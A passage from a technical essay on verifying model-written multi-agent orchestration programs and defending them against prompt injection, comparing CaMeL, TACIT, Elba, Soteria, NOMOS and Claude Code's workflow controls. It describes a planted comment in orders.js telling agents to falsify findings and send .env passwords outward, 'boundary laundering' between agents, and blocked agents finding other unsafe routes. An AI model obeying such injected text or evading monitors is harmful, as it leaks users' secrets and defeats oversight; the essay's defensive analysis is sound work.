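GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs, but four of its answers were wrong. The incorrect workflows set only the division to 0, which gave −10. They had no coordination errors, so no check on coordination could have found the mistake. Ten runs per model are too few to rank the models reliably, but the experiment shows that a workflow can coordinate its steps correctly and still give a wrong answer.

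### What the proof leaves out

Most importantly, the proof doesn't cover the content of the actions. The Reviewer's critique will arrive in the right order even if it is nonsense. The proof also covers only runs that end. It assumes that every loop eventually stops and that every model call returns, and calls that hang are left to future work. It also doesn't guarantee that the software running the agents gives each of them a turn. The agents can therefore still fail to finish, even though they never reach a position from which finishing is impossible.

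Deadlock-freedom also doesn't guarantee that the review comes before the action. In the example, the Executor carries out a risky plan while the Reviewer is still reading it, and the critique affects only the final summary. Bollig and colleagues designed the example that way and say so, but someone who skims the workflow and sees a human reviewer might well assume that the reviewer can stop the plan. To make that possible, the Executor would have to wait for the Reviewer's approval, sent directly or through the Planner, and a rejection would have to lead to a branch without the action. Software can check for such a chain of messages, and projection preserves its order. This check seems more useful to an auditor than one for deadlock-freedom, but somebody has to specify which reviews must come before which actions.

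ZipperGen's main guarantee matters less for programs in the style of Claude Code. In the permission audit, the subagents never message each other, and the program waits for all the verdicts before it starts the final report, so no finding can reach the report before it has been challenged. A subagent that never returns could still stall the run, but ZipperGen's proof doesn't cover that case either.

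### Assuming that each step works

Lean4Agent, the system that Wang and colleagues built, tries to check more of what a workflow means. Every step gets preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. A model writes these conditions from the step's plain-language instructions. The system then works in three layers:

1. **Structure.** Before the run, it checks that steps connect properly and that each value has a source. In one example, four searches run in parallel, but no step gathers their results, so the step that should merge them can't read them.
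2. **Meaning.** Also before the run, it checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs. In another example, one step produces a list of `snippets`, each with a text and a source, while the next expects `passages` with page numbers and a summary.
3. **Execution.** After a run, it checks whether each step really met its postconditions. Lean and ordinary code test the precise conditions, and a model judges the rest.

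The second layer assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold too. This assumption is called *LLMExec*. In the permission audit, it would mean that a checker with the right path can produce a correct finding. The assumption is reasonable for one short step and much less so for a whole run. If each of the forty checkers were independently right 95% of the time, the chance that all forty were right would be about 13%. Passing the second layer therefore shows that the plan's steps fit together, and only the third layer tests whether the agents carried them out.

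To find out whether the checks predict success, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. They then ran three that passed the second layer and three that failed it on five other models. On 50 hard software bugs, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. The passing workflows did better with all five models on both tasks. But with only three workflows in each group, one especially good or bad workflow could account for much of the gap.

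Many workflows failed the checks without containing an error in the ordinary sense. Of the 40 workflows for the paper questions, 21 failed the second layer, but only 8 still failed when Wang and colleagues removed the rules about the workflow as a whole, such as which earlier messages a step can see. One of these rules requires the agent to judge the options of a multiple-choice question independently or all together, so that its opinion of option A doesn't influence its opinion of option B. A workflow that ignores this sensible advice can still give correct answers. In the software task, one workflow failed because its later steps referred to earlier work they couldn't see. After the researchers gave those steps the conversation history, GPT-5.2 solved 62% of the 50 bugs instead of 52%.

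### A model that inspects the program

Many faults in an orchestration program are in the wording of its prompts, where a type checker can't find them. Liu and colleagues used a model to look for such faults while training DynaFlow. In the first stage of training, their lead agent learned from 2,257 JavaScript programs that a stronger model had written. A judge, DeepSeek's Flash model, then read each program along with the question it was meant to answer. It did not see the correct answer or the results of running the program. It looked for three defects, which are easy to imagine in the permission audit:

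- **Planted premises.** A prompt presents an unsupported claim as fact, for example by telling the challenger that the application has no shared permission test.
- **Steered verification.** The instructions or the answer format favour one conclusion. A prompt might ask the challenger to confirm a finding, or the schema might leave no way to reject it.
- **Lost information.** A subagent doesn't get something it needs, such as the path of the file it should read.

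The judge had to quote the passage behind each defect, and the researchers checked that the quotations were in the program. This check catches invented quotations, but the judge can still misjudge a real passage. The verdicts can also be debatable. In the permission audit, for example, challengers are told to "try to refute" each finding. A strict judge could call this steered verification, although the author included the instruction on purpose to counter the checkers' false alarms.

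Liu and colleagues don't report how often the judge agreed with people, so it is unclear how often people would have rejected the same programs. Wang and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. They asked GPT-5.5 to score their six workflows for each task. On the software task, it gave the three failing workflows a higher average score than the three passing ones (5.7 against 3.3), though it scored the passing ones higher on the paper questions. Six workflows per task is a tiny sample, but the software result suggests that a strong model can miss which information reaches which step.

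The second stage of training used only 712 of the 2,257 programs. After it, the share of the lead agent's programs with a major information-flow defect fell from 1.9% to 0.9%. If each of the 688 test questions produced one program, that is a drop from about 13 programs to 6. The model that selected the training programs also checked for these defects, so the lead agent may partly have learned to write programs that this model passes. Liu and colleagues give no before-and-after rates for planted premises or steered verification.

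A low defect rate can also be misleading, because the scoring counted a program's information flow as free of defects if the program passed nothing between subagents. The untrained model did relatively well on a related measure, logical continuity, because it often used a single subagent, which left few connections that could contain errors. Only 12.6% of its programs passed one subagent's output to another and told the second to use it, compared with 93.3% after the first training stage and 97.7% after the second.

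The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which shows how the programs affected accuracy. The subagents were copies of the untrained model throughout.

| Benchmark | Untrained, no program | Untrained, made to write a program | After stage 1, with a program | After stage 2, with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 93.3 | 76.7 | 96.7 | 100 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 96.7 | 100 |
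| AIME 2026 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 100 | 100 |
| PolyMATH (multilingual mathematics) | 74.0 | 70.0 | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 83.3 | 77.8 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 47.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| All questions | 71.5 | 75.9 | 85.5 | 88.1 |

Making the untrained model write programs lowered its accuracy on every benchmark except HotpotQA. On the three AIME contests, its correct answers fell from 84 out of 90 to 65. The gain on HotpotQA came mostly from web search, which was available only through a program. With search but no program, the untrained model would have scored about 77.5%, judging by the margins Liu and colleagues report.

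Training more than reversed the losses, but not all of the improvement came from better programs. Training also raised the model's score without a program, from 74% to 87% on PolyMATH. On GPQA-Diamond, the trained model scored 86.9% without a program and 84.9% with one. Liu and colleagues found GPQA-Diamond cases where a subagent had the right result but a later check or the final answer overrode it.

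The judge's contribution is hard to isolate. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, or about 18 questions, in the second stage, but Liu and colleagues report no comparison with 712 programs picked at random. Some of the gain might have come from more training on any programs of the same kind.

### The limits on the permission audit

The permission audit is about as easy to check as an orchestration program can be, because it is short and has no open-ended loops. Given the forty paths, software can work out that the program will request forty checkers, up to forty challengers, and one writer, or 41 to 81 subagents in total. The software can also work out that the writer starts only after the challengers have finished.

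A type checker would not catch the program's worst fault, which is that it silently drops failed checkers. A strict type checker requires the program to handle a `null` answer, but discarding the answer counts as handling it. Discarding it is wrong only because the user wants all forty files covered. That requirement appears nowhere in the code, and software can't test for it until somebody writes it down.

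The challengers' prompts contain a subtler problem. The program tells each challenger to read `s.file`, the path that the checker wrote in its answer, which is easy to mistake for one of the original forty paths. The schema requires only that it be text, so a checker can name the wrong file. The challenger will then read that file and may refute a correct finding. Software can trace where `s.file` comes from and warn that a model supplied it. Using the program's own copy of the path avoids the problem.

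Prompts built this way also limit what a reader can learn from the program. The challenger's prompt is a template with a gap for `s.evidence`, which a checker doesn't write until the program runs. The checker might quote the relevant function, quote the wrong one, or copy an instruction that someone hid in the file, and the template is the same in all three cases. A data-flow check can at least show which prompts will contain text from an untrusted file.

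Each call to `agent()` is opaque as well. The program sets the request and the format of the answer, but the subagent decides which files to open, which commands to run and when to stop. If two checkers edited the same file, they would interfere with each other, and neither edit would appear in the program.

Even when a program declares what an agent may not do, the agent can still do it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, extracted the declared agents, tools, restrictions and handovers from ten workflows written with OpenAI's software for building agents. They then generated requests meant to tempt agents into using forbidden tools, and found 23 violations in 248 probes. Their tests also triggered only 36 of the 48 declared handovers between agents, so a diagram taken from the code can include paths that runs seldom follow.

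JavaScript is a general-purpose language, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program in such a language, whether it will ever stop. The same reasoning rules out a perfect test for whether a program ever reaches a particular line. Any checker must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms, or leave some programs undecided. This limit matters little for an eleven-line program with a fixed list of files, but it matters more for one that keeps starting subagents until a reviewer is satisfied, because the number of rounds depends on a model's output.

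### Free code or a restricted language

A narrower language makes more questions answerable in advance, at the cost of some flexibility.

| Form of program | What the author can write | What software can establish before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Free JavaScript, as in Claude Code and DynaFlow | Any computation, with any number of subagents | Syntax, undefined names and many type errors, plus limits on simple loops |
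| Python with a fixed catalogue, as in Pydantic's design | Ordinary code that calls named agents | Also which agents the script can call |
| Timon's workflow language | Tasks, branches and loops built from listed tools | Also unknown tools and wrong parameters, and missing values with many false alarms |
| Lean4Agent's workflows | Typed steps with stated conditions | Also whether the plan fits together if every step succeeds |
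| ZipperGen | Named agents that use the four statements | Freedom from deadlock, and the order of reviews and actions |

The permission audit would need some redesign for ZipperGen. The JavaScript version starts one challenger for each suspected file, however many there are. In ZipperGen, the author has to name a workflow's agents in advance, so the audit would need a fixed set of challengers that works through the files in a loop. This would also cap the number of agents, but the program would be longer and harder to read.

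Models also tend to make mistakes in unfamiliar languages. Half of the models in the arithmetic experiment never produced a valid ZipperGen workflow, and the high defect rate that Masoumzadeh and colleagues found was for code in a language new to the model. JavaScript and Python have an advantage because models have seen so much of both. That advantage has probably shrunk, since GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, already wrote valid ZipperGen workflows at the first attempt.

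A developer could also keep JavaScript but allow only a subset of it. A checker might reject any program that starts subagents other than through the three standard functions, or that contains a loop without a maximum number of rounds. The permission audit would pass unchanged. Models would still write in a language they know well, and software could check more properties of the programs they write. The checker could return a rejected program to the model with the reason, as in ZipperGen, or send it to a person.

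For faults that depend on the run itself, the program can carry its own test. One more line in the permission audit would list the files whose checkers failed:

```javascript
const unchecked = args.files.filter((file, i) => !checks[i])
```

If the program returns this list along with the report, a reader can see that one file is missing. A static check can confirm before the run that the program makes and returns the list, though it can't predict which checker will fail.

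## Can the program be made to obey rules about data and tools?

Suppose the permission audit covers a file, `orders.js`, that has a prompt injection in a comment. The comment contains instructions for any agent that reads the file to report that no permission test is missing and to send the passwords in `.env` to an outside address. A static check of the program won't find the comment, because the program contains the file's path but not its contents.

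A rule against such an attack has to distinguish text that the user wrote from text that an agent found in a file, and passwords from data that may leave the machine. That is hard in a conversation, where everything shares one context window and the comment might influence any later action. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that once a tool's output has made a context untrusted, the context stays untrusted. A strict rule would then block every sensitive action for the rest of the conversation.

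A program gives the software smaller units to work with. The text of a file is one named value, and the finding based on it is another. Sending an email is an explicit call with a recipient and a body, and software can trace how data from the file reaches that body. A policy can therefore apply to a single argument of a call. For example, it can require that the body of an outgoing email never depend on `.env`.

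### Labels and capabilities

Such policies rest on two old ideas from computer security. One is information-flow control, which attaches a label to each value and carries the label along as the program computes. The label can record who may read the value, which protects secrets, and where the value came from, which shows whether an outsider could have influenced it. A summary that draws on both a password file and a public web page would be labeled secret and untrusted.

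A capability is a value that code must hold to perform an action, such as reading one folder. Code can pass a capability on or narrow it, but can't forge one. A checker that holds only a capability for `orders.js` can't open `.env`, even if a comment contains instructions to do so. Capabilities limit which actions are possible, unlike labels, which limit where data may go. Confusingly, CaMeL, a leading system for AI agents, calls its labels capabilities.

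### Planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. It splits an agent into two models, so that the one that plans never sees text an attacker could have written. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails, files or web pages.
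2. An interpreter runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a name from an email, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
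5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function. The function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the system to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before anything read the channel. But the attacker can post a false address, and the quarantined model may return it. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block the call, but it would also block legitimate messages to Bob, because his real address comes from the same channel.

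*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example for secrets. A program passes Alice's private notes and an attacker's email to the quarantined model, asks for a reply, and sends it. If the system has two models but no labels, the email can make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply. With labels, the interpreter refuses to send the reply. Even then, an attacker who can see the refused calls and their arguments learns something about the notes.

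### What the rules cost

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for these defences, gives an agent tasks in four simulated settings (banking, office work, Slack and travel) and plants injections in the data the agent reads. In CaMeL's original tests with two models, 1 of 1,926 attacks succeeded, according to figures reprinted in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

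Agents complete fewer legitimate tasks with CaMeL. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives CaMeL's headline result as 77% of tasks completed, against 84% without the defence, and reports losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. In later reruns with newer models, the policies reduced task completion especially sharply in two settings, banking and Slack. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, and Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran the 21 Slack tasks once.

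| Setting and model | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack, Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack, GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

Both columns include the split into two models, so the difference between the columns comes from the policies. The split alone stops many attacks. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, and in 97 of them the attack needs a tool call that a program for the task would not normally contain.

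Yet two attacks of this kind succeeded when the policies were off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and the privileged model wrote a loop that read the instructions and called whichever tool each one named. The attacker could therefore choose the tools through the file without changing the program. Reviewers of model-written programs should look for loops like this, because they let data act as instructions.

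Labels are also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when an assignment runs. If the program skips an assignment because a bank balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, even though the value now reveals something about the balance. An injection can't write such a branch into the program, so this flaw matters mainly if the privileged model is careless or compromised. A more ordinary flaw is that inserting an untrusted value into a text template made the value trusted, and the permission audit builds its prompts from such templates.

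Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language whose label tracking they proved sound in Lean. An agent written in it completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completes more tasks partly because the model can make exceptions by adding an *endorsement*, which marks a particular untrusted value as trusted. The model does this while writing its program, before any outside data can influence it, and a reviewer can find every endorsement in the program's text. Both successful attacks depended on an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

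CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, as the program makes it. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks the whole program before it runs. It works out the possible orders of calls and tests them against rules, such as a rule that the incident team must approve before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. If a path through the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and revises the program before any tool has run. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop could stop or continue after any round, so it may reject some safe programs.

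### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and the protection can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database, and an agent that sends notifications. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

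The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs with and without the attack. But the orchestrator put the summary into its prompt for the notification agent, which treats prompts from the orchestrator as requests from its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted instruction as trusted and wrote a program that also sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

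The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for labelled data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that the constructed attack is better evidence for the extra channel than the benchmark is. Multi-CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models. These tests ran without data policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could change which tools the agents call.

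The permission audit has the same weakness, because the checker's `evidence` goes straight into the challenger's prompt.

### Rejecting programs with types

A type checker can enforce some of these rules before the program runs. Odersky and colleagues have the agent write its actions in Scala 3, a language whose experimental *capture checking* records in each function's type which capabilities the function uses. Their system, TACIT, wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`. The agent can compute with the contents only through `map`, which accepts functions that hold no capabilities:

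```scala
val secret = readClassified("passwords.txt")
secret.map(text => text.length)         // accepted
secret.map(text => report.write(text))  // rejected
```

The first function only counts characters, and its result stays wrapped. The second uses `report`, a capability to write to a file, so the compiler rejects the program. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents and the agent sees only asterisks. When the agent needs a summary of a secret document, it has to pass the document to a separate model that the user trusts.

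Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each faced 120 combinations of a task and an injection, plus 11 requests in which the user tried to extract secrets directly or by posing as someone with authority. Neither model leaked anything with the wrapper. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. The wrapper protected secrets even when the model cooperated with the attacker, while training alone did not reliably protect them.

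Writing in Scala had little effect on ordinary performance. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with normal tool calls. On software bugs, MiniMax scored 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it. On AgentDojo, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded against TACIT, the same as against CaMeL, but the results for completing tasks were mixed. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed 64.3% of travel tasks, compared with 1.4% for CaMeL.

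Zhou and colleagues use Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows what effects it can have. In their system, Elba, the developer's code and the agent's code share one type system. Their main example is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In simplified form, the rule consists of two type signatures:

```haskell
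dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

One function takes a paper's identifier and returns a trusted entry, and nothing else can create one. A second function writes to the file and accepts only trusted entries. The agent can sort and filter entries, but the type checker rejects any program that writes an invented one. In a test on 100 topics, Elba produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002.

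Elba's agents can start subagents, which work under the same policy as their parent or a stricter one. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, which can't use any tools, an Elba subagent can read untrusted data and still call tools, but it loses privileges once it has read the data. Elba enforces these flow rules with labels while the program runs, so a program can pass the type checker and still stop halfway.

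With its policies on, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL. All four models resisted every ordinary attack in the benchmark even without the policies. To test whether the policies were needed, Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's instructions with the attacker's, in 735 runs per model. Without policies, 114 to 310 of these attacks succeeded per model. The policies stopped all of them, but reduced the number of completed tasks per model from 494–558 to 294–351.

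### Checking the plan and watching the run

Many policies concern the order of permitted actions. An airline's agent may cancel bookings, for instance, but only after confirming that the passenger hasn't flown yet. In Soteria, a system from He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, a model writes a plan as a set of states and tool calls with conditions for moving between them. An automated prover then tries to establish three properties:

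- Every tool call meets the tool's stated conditions, such as a positive payment amount.
- The plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end state.
- Every possible run of the plan obeys the policy.

In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the booking is less than 24 hours old, and cancels it. The plan doesn't check whether the passenger has flown, so Soteria rejects it and has the model repair it. If the model can't produce a fully verified plan in eight tries, Soteria goes ahead with the best one it has.

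The agent carrying out the plan is still a language model and may depart from it. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the rules and the calls made so far, and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent then sees the remaining steps of the plan, which give it a permitted way to continue. This guidance seems to matter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes.

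He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. None of its runs broke a rule, while no alternative kept more than 93% of its runs free of violations. Soteria's perfect score is close to guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The researchers also corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The number of tasks completed is a better measure of how well the method works. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

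| Tasks | Completed with no safeguards, violations included | Completed without a violation, best alternative | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Long file and document tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria helped a great deal with customer service, where procedures are standard and the planner can reuse verified pieces. It completed fewer of the long tasks than an unguarded agent, but completed more of them without a violation. A further test on the airline tasks showed that the guarantee comes from the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plan raised the share of runs without a violation from 74% to 80%, and the monitor raised it to 100%.

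### The comment in `orders.js`

In the style of CaMeL, the permission audit would read each file through the interpreter and pass the text to a checker without tools:

```python
for path in files:
    text = read_file(path)
    finding = ask_quarantined("Does any function lack a permission test?", text, Finding)
```

The comment can no longer make a checker send anything, but the checker also can't open other files, so it will raise a false alarm whenever a permission test sits in shared code in another file. The planner can't correct for this because, as *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out, it can't reason about content it never reads. Elba's approach would let the checker follow the reference to the shared code and remove only its ability to contact the outside.

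An attacker could try several things with the comment, and different rules apply to each.

| What the comment tries to do | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the passwords to an outside address | Checkers can't read `.env` or use the network | Stopped |
| Get the challenger to open `.env`, by naming it in the `file` field | The challenger's path must come from the program's original list | Stopped |
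| Give the challenger new instructions through `evidence` | Evidence travels as labelled data, separate from instructions | No new tool calls, but the verdict may still be wrong |
| Make the checker answer `missing: false` | None | Succeeds |

The last attempt succeeds because `false` is a permitted answer from a permitted call. The finding has the required format and goes where findings are supposed to go. Its label doesn't distinguish it from the other findings, because all forty come from source files and have the same label. A rule against using untrusted findings would block the whole audit. Odersky and colleagues say their own system has this limit. It keeps the agent's actions within bounds, but the agent may still produce wrong results.

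The program makes this attack easier by sending only the flagged files to challengers, so nobody rechecks a file that a checker has cleared. The user could have the program send some cleared files to challengers too, though the challengers would read the same comment. A better defence might be to require checkers to quote the permission test in every function, and to have ordinary code confirm that each quotation is in the file. The attacker would then have to plant something that looks like a real test, which is harder than writing a comment but still possible.

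### Writing the right rules

These systems enforce a policy exactly as written, including any mistakes in it. For example, a rule that each checker may read only its own file causes the false alarms about shared code, even though it sounds like good practice.

Yu and colleagues measured such mistakes by having a model with 26 billion parameters turn written company policies into rules for an agent's tool calls. One policy required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. The model also applied this requirement to eight tools that only read or calculate, so the agent would have needed confirmation to look up a flight's status. Another policy told the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have continued.

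This sort of structural defect appeared in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. A much larger model also produced some of the same defects. Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, finds these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs, then repairs or discards the faulty rules. It also merged duplicates and dropped rules that the model produced inconsistently, which left 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules in the end.

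Among tool calls that changed something, the surviving rules cut the share that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues counted violations with separate rules they had written by hand, which makes this a fairer test than Soteria's. The test also showed that 21 of the 40 violations remaining in the shop broke two clauses that the generated rules didn't cover.

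Some generated rules are well formed but wrong. One policy required a telephone company's agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The generated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one. NOMOS caught the error by replaying the rule over records of earlier successful runs, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. A saved orchestration program could be tested the same way, but a program that a model has just written has no earlier runs to replay.

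Stricter rules can also block most of the useful work. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one repair to the generated rules reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. Legitimate Slack tasks often involve contacting people whose names the agent finds in messages, and the rules can't distinguish those names from ones supplied by an attacker.

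Models may by now write better rules than the model that Yu and colleagues used. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, but they rate most of the evidence in this field as very uncertain. For now, someone who knows the policy has to read the rules. This took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark, and they ended up with 24 to 41 rules. That effort makes sense for an airline that handles the same requests every day, but less so for a program that runs once, unless a general set of rules covers it.

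### Subagents with their own tools

A checked program controls only what passes through it, and in Claude Code the subagents use their tools outside it. A subagent with command-line access can start a separate Python program that opens `.env` and sends its contents anywhere the network allows. Neither a type checker nor a label on the orchestration program's values would catch this, because none of it appears in that program.

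Odersky and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in TACIT. Once an agent starts an outside command, the compiler's guarantee no longer applies, and safety depends on which commands the developer has allowed. They recommend adding a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that a process can reach. But a sandbox can't replace flow rules. If a checker is allowed to read a private file and contact a model provider, a sandbox permits both steps and doesn't detect when the file's contents go to the provider.

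Elba avoids the problem by making subagents write their actions in the same checked language as the parent. Multi-CaMeL does something similar by running every agent under CaMeL. The other methods have less to offer a system with many agents so far:

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| CaMeL | One agent, split into two models |
| Multi-CaMeL | Agents that call other agents |
| TACIT | One agent; the design allows a parent to give subagents some of its capabilities |
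| Elba | An agent and the subagents it starts |
| Soteria | One agent |
| NOMOS | One agent |

For any of these rules to cover the permission audit, the software would have to enforce it inside each of the audit's 41 to 81 subagents as well as in the eleven lines of code that start them.

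## What control do people keep over a run?

Beyond the policies written in advance, a person can control a run directly by refusing to start it, watching it, stopping it, or changing it partway. Claude Code allows all of these for orchestration programs, but some work less well than they seem to.

### Approving the program

Once the lead agent has written the program for the permission audit, a user at the command line should, according to Anthropic's documentation, see a prompt with the planned phases and options to start the run, cancel it or view the program. The user can also open the program in an editor, or add a comment when approving or declining the run.

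The phases are only labels. "Check, challenge, report" would summarise the audit accurately but would not show the line that discards failed checkers. The user can find that line only by opening the program, which they don't have to do.

Some users never see the prompt, depending on their permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need their consent. Someone who runs a saved workflow by name can turn off the prompt for that workflow in that project, but Claude Code doesn't offer this option for a program the model has just written. When other software runs Claude Code in the background, no prompt appears, and a standing rule, the developer's own code or a classifier (a model that reviews proposed actions) can approve the launch. In its announcement of the feature, Anthropic recommends auto mode, which uses this classifier.

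Users can also let the model decide whether to start a workflow. When the ultracode setting is on, the lead agent plans a workflow for every substantial task, and one request can lead to several workflows in a row. Typing the word "ultracode" in a prompt requests a workflow for that task only. The word doesn't trigger a workflow when it appears in a comment that other software relays into the conversation, so an attacker can't start one just by planting the word there.

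### Watching and stopping

Once the run starts, the subagents work under the user's permission rules. In mid-2026, according to the guide *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, Claude Code approved their file edits automatically but could still ask about commands and web requests that the user hadn't already allowed. Anthropic suggests allowing the necessary tools before a long run to avoid interruptions. A user who does this approves a whole type of action before seeing any example of it.

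In auto mode, the classifier reviews what the subagents do. It treats the prompts the program sends them as computed text, not as user requests. This should help against the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated, where one agent passed an attacker's text to another as if it were the user's instruction.

The user can stop any subagent from the progress view. In the permission audit, this changes the result because Claude Code treats a stopped subagent as having failed. Stopping a checker drops its file from the report, while stopping a challenger keeps the finding it was challenging in the report. The user would have to read the program to know this.

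Stopping the whole run avoids that problem, but it may not take effect immediately. The run stays on the user's list while any subagent's process is still alive, and the user can send the stop signal again. An administrator can turn off workflows for an organisation, which prevents new runs but doesn't stop any already in progress.

### Changing course midway

Suppose the user notices, after twenty checks, the folder whose files share a permission test. In a conversation, the user can interrupt the lead agent and tell it about the folder in one sentence, and the lead agent can include the correction in the next prompts it writes. Subagents already at work would still have their old prompts.

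According to BestHub's *Scaling AI Agents with Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows*, the only input a user can give a workflow during a run is an answer to a permission prompt. Even to make an exception for one folder, the user has to stop the run, edit the orchestration program or ask the lead agent to edit it, and relaunch it, which reuses some of the finished results.

Editing the program works better when a correction should apply to every remaining subagent. The program puts the new wording into each prompt, while a lead agent might paraphrase it or leave it out of some prompts.

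Users who expect to make decisions partway through can split the work into several workflows, which BestHub recommends when a person needs to sign off between stages. For the permission audit, one program could run the forty checkers and return their findings. The user could read the six suspicious findings, correct any misunderstanding about shared code, and then start a second program to challenge those findings. This gives the user some of the flexibility of a conversation where it is most useful.

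### Limits and advice

Claude Code enforces some of its limits, while others are only advice to the user or the model. The agent caps in this table are from *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* as of mid-2026.

| Control | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on agents working at once | 16, or fewer on small machines | The software enforces it |
| Cap on agents in one run | 1,000 | The software enforces it |
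| Restarts of a stalled agent | 5 | The call fails if the next attempt also stalls |
| Size guideline | A number of agents that depends on the setting | The lead agent receives it as advice, and the user's prompt can override it |
| Large-run warning | More than 25 agents, or a projected 1.5 million tokens | The user sees a warning, and the run continues |

A permission audit with 47 subagents would normally trigger the warning, but nothing would stop the audit. The cap of 1,000 is meant to catch runaway loops and is far too high to affect this audit. The cap would affect an audit of 4,000 files, but it applies to each run separately, so the lead agent could divide the files among five programs.

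A cap on the number of agents also does little to limit the damage any one of them can do, because a single subagent with permission to delete files can delete a whole folder.

A user who wants a lower limit can have it written into the program. If the code stops after starting fifty subagents, the lead agent can't exceed that number during the run, because the program starts them. A static check can confirm the limit is there. This is an advantage over asking a lead agent to use no more than fifty, although software that runs a conversation could also enforce a count.

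### How much access do subagents get?

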